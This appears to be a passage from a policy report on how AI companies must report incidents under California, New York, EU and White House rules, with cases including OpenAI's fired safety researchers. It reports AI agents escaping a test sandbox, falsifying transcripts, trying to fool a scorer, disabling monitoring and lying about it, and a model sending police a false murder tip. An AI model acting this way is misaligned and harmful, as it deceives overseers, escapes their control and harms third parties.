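AI companies have no neutral body that interviews staff who report near misses, keeps their names confidential and warns other companies. An engineer who sees an agent almost delete a database can tell her manager, a government office or a journalist.

Copying ASRS would fix only part of the problem. It protects pilots from the FAA, but their airlines can still discipline them. An AI engineer has no licence to lose, so she probably worries more about her employer. Her identity would also be harder to hide. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, but perhaps a dozen people know that an unreleased model reached the internet on a particular night. If NASA's analysts removed enough detail to protect those dozen people, other companies might learn very little.

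### Reporting duties for AI companies

Governments have mostly put the duty to report on companies instead. The table compares the main rules for AI.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline and recipient | Penalty for false statements | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Certain deaths, injuries and catastrophes, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely | 15 days after discovery, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million, for statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the company's safety framework | Bans retaliation against certain employees |
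| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Largely the same | 72 hours, to a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None of its own |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay", to the EU's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, for misleading answers to the regulator | EU whistleblower directive |
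| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, postponed until December 2027 at the earliest | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure, to a national authority | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for misleading answers to the regulator | EU whistleblower directive |
| White House demand, October 2026 | "Security incidents", not further defined | Immediately, to the government and those affected | None specified | None mentioned |

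#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so an ordinary loss of customer data would fall far below the threshold.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI did not have to report even the Hugging Face break-in, because the law requires a report only when there is death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

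KQED may be right about the result, but it leaves out the trigger for a model deceiving its developer, which doesn't require an injury. That trigger exempts only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Its agents falsified parts of their transcripts and tried to learn how to fool a scorer, which arguably counts as deceiving OpenAI. The state would still have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could reply that the falsified entries were small experiments.

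The company first decides whether an incident meets this definition, so a close case may never reach the state. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* mentions two later cases in which OpenAI's models disabled monitoring systems during tasks. In one, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about doing so. Whether a user counts as the developer might depend on whether they worked at OpenAI.

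The public can't request the reports that companies file. A clause reproduced by Counsel Stack exempts both company and employee reports from California's public-records law. This may encourage companies to be frank about security flaws. But it also means that someone at Hugging Face who could spot a false statement about the break-in might never see what OpenAI had told the state.

The ban on false statements covers only materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for the largest companies, about whether they follow their own published safety framework. It exempts statements a company made reasonably and in good faith. The manager's "brief unavailability, operator error" in the invented incident would not break this law even if the manager knew it was wrong.

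Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Most of these companies would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a public case than about the fine.

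#### Which employees California protects

SB 53 bars developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees for disclosing a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger or violation exists, but doesn't have to be right. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about the report. Frontline staff at most organisations discussed so far had no such guarantee.

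SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An on-call engineer might not qualify, and the engineer in the invented incident would not, because her company only uses an agent. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill's protections. If somebody at Irregular, the outside company that helped to run Anthropic's tests, had noticed the open internet connection, SB 53 would not have protected them. The EU's whistleblower directive does cover contractors and their staff.

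The law also protects an employee's disclosure only if it is made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety researchers.

#### The White House demand

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted forms on real websites, including government ones. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had set up a few days earlier, responded that notification and repair after such incidents were "not optional", according to Khaleej Times. It warned that it would not tolerate late reports, but RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that the task force specified no penalties.

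It isn't clear that companies have a legal duty to report incidents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration's September framework for advanced AI included no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release. On October 17, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, said it was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due around February 1, 2027.

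Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has suggested that outside auditors could report to companies' boards while the government keeps the power to check their claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This could improve accuracy more than a shorter deadline would, because companies would have a reason to check their reports before submitting them if they expected someone else to check them later.

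### Early reports and corrections

A short deadline gets a warning out quickly, but the first account may be wrong. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, 2026. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23, when OpenAI was still describing its main model as "pre-release", a label it corrected a week later. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4, when OpenAI's public explanation was that the agents had been trying to get test answers. The outside researchers' different explanation did not come out until August 26.

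California reduces this problem by requiring little information. Its form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The form doesn't have to include a cause, so nobody has to guess at one. A developer that later learns more "may file an amended report", but that clause doesn't require it to, so the state could be left with an incorrect description.

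The EU's rules provide for corrections. A company can send an incomplete first report on a high-risk system and complete it later. For general-purpose models, companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The EU's arrangement is the most sensible of the five, although the only deadline for companies that haven't signed the code is "without undue delay".

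Updates improve a report only if the person who writes them knows the facts. Cruise sent federal regulators an update that did not mention the dragging because the paralegal who wrote it did not know about it. A regulator could guard against this by requiring companies to name someone who saw the incident or its data, and by asking that person directly whether the report is complete.

### The OpenAI dismissals

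OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report carried by KJZZ. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

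Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal article, describes what led to the dismissals. In September, OpenAI was looking for the source of a news story about the design of its Astra model. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings held at the same time.

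#### What each side says

Korbak says OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal about keeping models' reasoning readable with Greenblatt, but says OpenAI had authorised the conversation and he had removed company secrets first.

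Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that when she later opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

OpenAI says it dismissed them for violating clear policies on sensitive information, and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had violated the policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in a public letter, but did not say what it was. The company says using Signal wasn't approved but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. In Wang's case, it told the Journal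 that it had no problem with the email access itself, so no public explanation matches the one she says she received.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it is keeping private for legal reasons or out of fairness to the researchers. The deleted messages might have helped either side. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, but using them also destroyed what could have been his best defence.

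#### The effect on other staff

Whoever is right, other employees have seen two people who helped with an outside investigation lose their jobs soon afterwards, without a clear public reason. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and those colleagues haven't spoken publicly, but their fear would be reasonable. Wang worries that staff will be too frightened to tell auditors the truth.

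OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that these included keeping outside auditors and an open culture. The newsletter thezvi points out that OpenAI would say this whether or not it meant it. Clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which the letter asked for, would be a better sign. If OpenAI wrote down which subjects are off limits and whom to ask when in doubt, an employee could talk to an auditor without guessing what might get her fired.

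Anthropic has partly done this. Under its agreement with METR, employees are to share information except in certain categories, including model designs. That is a reasonable commercial limit, but such an agreement wouldn't have resolved Balesni's problem, because his safety concern was about model design.

California's law might not protect someone in Korbak's position either. If OpenAI dismissed him for talking to METR, he might find that the law doesn't protect disclosures to METR. His warnings inside the company are more likely to be protected, provided they went to someone with authority over him or the power to act on them, and he had reasonable cause to believe they disclosed a specific and substantial danger. In court he would have to show that protected warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway,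 and a general reference to trust would not be enough.

#### What Congress asked

On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They set a deadline of November 13.

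In the same letter, the lawmakers say, citing the New York Times, that two employees warned executives in the months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. The lawmakers also say that OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

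If the newspaper's account is correct, the staff spoke up without special protection and the executives heard them, so a confidential channel would have made little difference. A rule requiring executives to record such warnings, and their reasons for rejecting them, would at least have given Congress and the investigators documents to request.

In many cases, OpenAI's November agreements with outside research organisations let it choose which employees the researchers may talk to. A nervous employee will presumably say less if she knows the company picked her for the interview.

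### The false murder tip

A reporting deadline can do little about an incident that nobody has noticed, such as the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to Philadelphia police. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a police website about unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, in which the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The model left the name and contact fields blank, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*.

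The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms in general.

Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days between its arrival and the notification. A report nine days after discovery would have met a 15-day deadline that starts on discovery, like California's, but missed New York's 72-hour deadline.

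But neither state's law would have required a report, even after New York's takes effect. The tip hurt nobody, created no obvious risk of catastrophe, and deceived the police rather than Anthropic. The White House made its demand only after Anthropic had disclosed the case, so the company presumably reported it voluntarily. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, since the police hadn't known about the tip and might never have traced it to an AI model.

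To prevent the longer delay, a law would have to require companies to look for incidents as well as report them. For instance, it could require them to check every test in which a model can reach real websites within a few days of the test. Without such a duty, a strict reporting deadline could give companies a reason not to look, because the time limit starts only when they find an incident.

Anthropic included the tip in its claim of "minimal real-world impact", but said it did not want to play down the findings, because the same behaviour could do far more harm as models become more capable. The police accepted that the effects were limited but stressed that the tip concerned real victims and grieving families. The two sides disagree mainly about how much weight to give what nearly happened. The tip went to the spam folder and never reached detectives, and officials did not explain why.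 If that was luck, the low impact is a poor measure of how dangerous the model's behaviour was.

The police were not the only organisation affected. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk. Someone who read only the police statement would think the tip was a single strange event.

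### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state can also sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under public-nuisance and unfair-competition law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests were strictly controlled while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. General laws like these can apply to a misleading statement that SB 53 doesn't cover, but only long after the statement has misled people.

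The attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in September. In his complaint, he accuses the company of answering with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and cites its technical report, the independent investigation and its notices to affected organisations. No court has tested either account.

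According to Inc. Russia (2026), the attorney general says OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, and that most of these cases had not been public. If so, OpenAI told many of the victims, as a responsible company should, but each victim knew only about its own case.
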